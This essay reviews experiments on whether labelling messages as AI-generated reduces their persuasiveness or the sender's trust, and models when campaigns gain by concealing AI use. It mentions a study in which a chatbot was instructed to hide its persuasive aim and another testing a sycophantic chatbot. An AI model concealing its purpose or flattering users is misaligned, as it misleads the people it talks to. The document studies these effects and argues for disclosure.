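Experiments on written arguments give little support to lawmakers' hope that labels will make people wary. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write messages in favor of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

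The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the average effect by a little under two points, or less than a fifth. Almost 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference.

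Restraint groups can take only limited comfort from this, because Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people had strong opinions and used messages that relied on evidence, not personal stories. Their label also described the AI as an expert, which a legal notice would not do. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the European approach on a chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

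| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably had no effect because at least 98 percent of participants in every group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The instructions did contain new information, and participants who read them also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it.

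But these participants had just learned that the campaign had ordered its chatbot to conceal its purpose, and they may have been reacting to that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the information together, so they could not separate the effects of its parts. A restraint group whose published instructions contained no order to hide anything might lose less than half of its effect. Nobody has tested this on a chatbot like Samin's, which states its purpose from the start.

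It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices displayed above a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI label again had no significant effect. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot but made little difference to whether people took its advice.

Labels seem to matter more on video. FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the AAPC Foundation, which is connected to the political consultants' association. Researchers put AI disclaimers on both real and fake political videos, and viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted those videos less. A restraint group that used AI only to clean up the sound on a genuine interview might therefore lose trust by giving it the same label as a deepfake.

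### Whether admitting AI use costs trust

People can accept an argument and still think less of whoever sent it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the person explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use.

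According to the publishing journal's summary (OBHDP, 2025), the loss occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Restraint groups therefore can't count on people to excuse a label just because the law requires it.

Schilke and Reimann again found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, and tried to explain why. Participants thought that people who disclosed AI use were working in a less typical way, and so saw them as less committed and less authentic. The doubt about commitment would be especially damaging to a letter from a constituent. It would matter less for an explanatory leaflet, which people generally read for information rather than to judge how much the author cares.

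*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the closest test on politics, with 1,800 participants each in the United States and Britain. Participants read about a campaign that planned to use either a human or a chatbot to contact people about an issue they considered important, with the aim of either informing or persuading them. In both countries, participants judged AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom of opinion than human outreach, and they trusted the organization less when it used AI. Openly persuasive outreach had similar negative effects, even when a human would be doing it.

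This is compatible with the chatbot experiment by the same researchers, where the AI label did not hurt the campaign's image. Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, and nearly everyone knew it, so it did not compare chatbots with humans. The earlier study did, though its participants only imagined being contacted. A restraint group that replaced its canvassers with a chatbot would probably lose some trust, with or without a label.

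Smaller studies are less consistent. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, detailed accounts of how journalists had used AI lowered trust, but a one-line disclosure did not. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025), an advertising experiment with 304 people, found that a label could lower trust in the organization through one mechanism and raise it through another. The evidence also comes from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that the main disclosure experiments it reviewed all used American, Dutch or British samples.

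Charities are the organizations most similar to restraint groups, but the available figures on them cover their practices, not the effects of those practices. In a survey that Charity Digital describes, 16.4 percent of charities used AI-generated images, and 56 percent of respondents who used them did not label them consistently.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, measured the damage done when undisclosed AI use is exposed. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the messages, and others saw no label or a denial that AI was used. A final group saw no label but read afterwards that, according to news reports, the agency had used AI for such messages and decided not to disclose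 it. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the messages.

Participants who learned about the AI afterwards trusted the agency 0.50 points less, on a 7-point scale, than those who saw an up-front label. But the up-front label made the messages 0.18 points less credible, and people learned less from them. Long and colleagues report a 17 percent loss of learning, but this seems to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer. At the participants' average score, the share of correct answers would fall by about three percentage points. Denying AI use did not make the messages significantly more credible than saying nothing about it, so PauseAI would probably gain little by labelling its posters "made by humans".

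### When concealment pays

These findings give campaigns an incentive to hide their use of AI when they think nobody will find out. Let *d* be the trust a group loses by disclosing, *x* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *p* the probability of exposure. If the group is going to use AI anyway and cares only about trust, it should disclose when

*d* < *px*.

The break-even probability of exposure is *d*/*x*, where *d* is the loss of trust from disclosure and *x* is the loss from exposure. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points. If an up-front label lowers trust by the same amount, exposure lowers it by 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.68 points, and disclosure is the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 26 percent.

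The true figure may be much lower, because the paper also reports that early disclosure did not affect trust in the agency. That is consistent with the 0.18 drop if 0.18 is an average over everyone who learned of the AI, early or late. With two early groups and one late group of equal size, the up-front label would have lowered trust by only 0.18 − 0.50/3, or about 0.01 points, and exposure would have lowered it by about 0.51. The break-even probability would then be about 3 percent.

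Neither number applies directly to a restraint group. The CDC is famous and the messages were uncontroversial, whereas few people have heard of most restraint groups, and those groups have opponents who would publicize a scandal. But the number of messages matters whichever figure is closer. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to exposure, a campaign's overall chance of exposure reaches 3 percent after about 300 messages and 26 percent after about 3,000. A volunteer who uses AI to polish one letter therefore runs little risk, but a campaign that uses AI to send messages at scale soon passes both thresholds.

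The formula also leaves out the harm to other groups. Suppose a group would lose 2 units of trust by disclosing its use of AI, while exposure would lose it 6 and the rest of the movement 10. If the group considered only its own losses, it would hide its use of AI unless the chance of exposure was above 33 percent. For the movement as a whole, disclosure is better whenever that chance is above 12.5 percent. Coalitions have good reason to set a common rule on disclosure, because members who decide alone will conceal too often.

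A group can avoid both problems by having a person write the message. This makes sense for a personal appeal, but less for translating a leaflet into twelve languages. The trade-off could change as AI becomes more common. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, thought it unclear whether the loss of trust would last.

The formula includes only the campaign's losses, so concealment is the better choice under it whenever the chance of exposure is small enough. But someone who receives a desperate email about AI has an interest in knowing whether a frightened person wrote it, regardless of whether a journalist ever investigates.

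Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot lost about half of its effect when people learned its purpose and instructions. A campaign that hides such information to keep that half is relying on agreement that people would have withheld if they had known. The campaign is a poor judge of when its audience is better off not knowing, even though disclosure might leave some people worse informed. Those people may resist a good argument merely because they know someone wants to persuade them.

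### What a label cannot settle

People can object to a message even when they know where it came from. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she sometimes receives five political texts a day and that they leave her "super, super annoyed" before she knows who sent them. Labels would address her complaint that she can't tell who is on the other side, but they wouldn't reduce the number of texts. A bot on the Reddit forum would have broken the moderators' ban on bots even if it had been labeled.

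Labels also do little to reduce the volume of messages. Even if all 20,000 emails to the air-quality board had carried accurate AI labels, officials would still have had to read or sort them.

How a disclosure law affects a richer campaign's advantage depends on what it makes campaigns disclose. An AI label that doesn't change persuasion leaves that advantage unchanged. If campaigns also had to reveal their chatbots' instructions, and this halved every chatbot's effect, each side would persuade half as many people, so the gap between them would halve but the ratio would stay the same. That could help a poorer group whose members can talk to their neighbors, but it would hurt one that has only a chatbot. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' campaigns did, so a rule that makes AI less useful may hurt challengers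 more.
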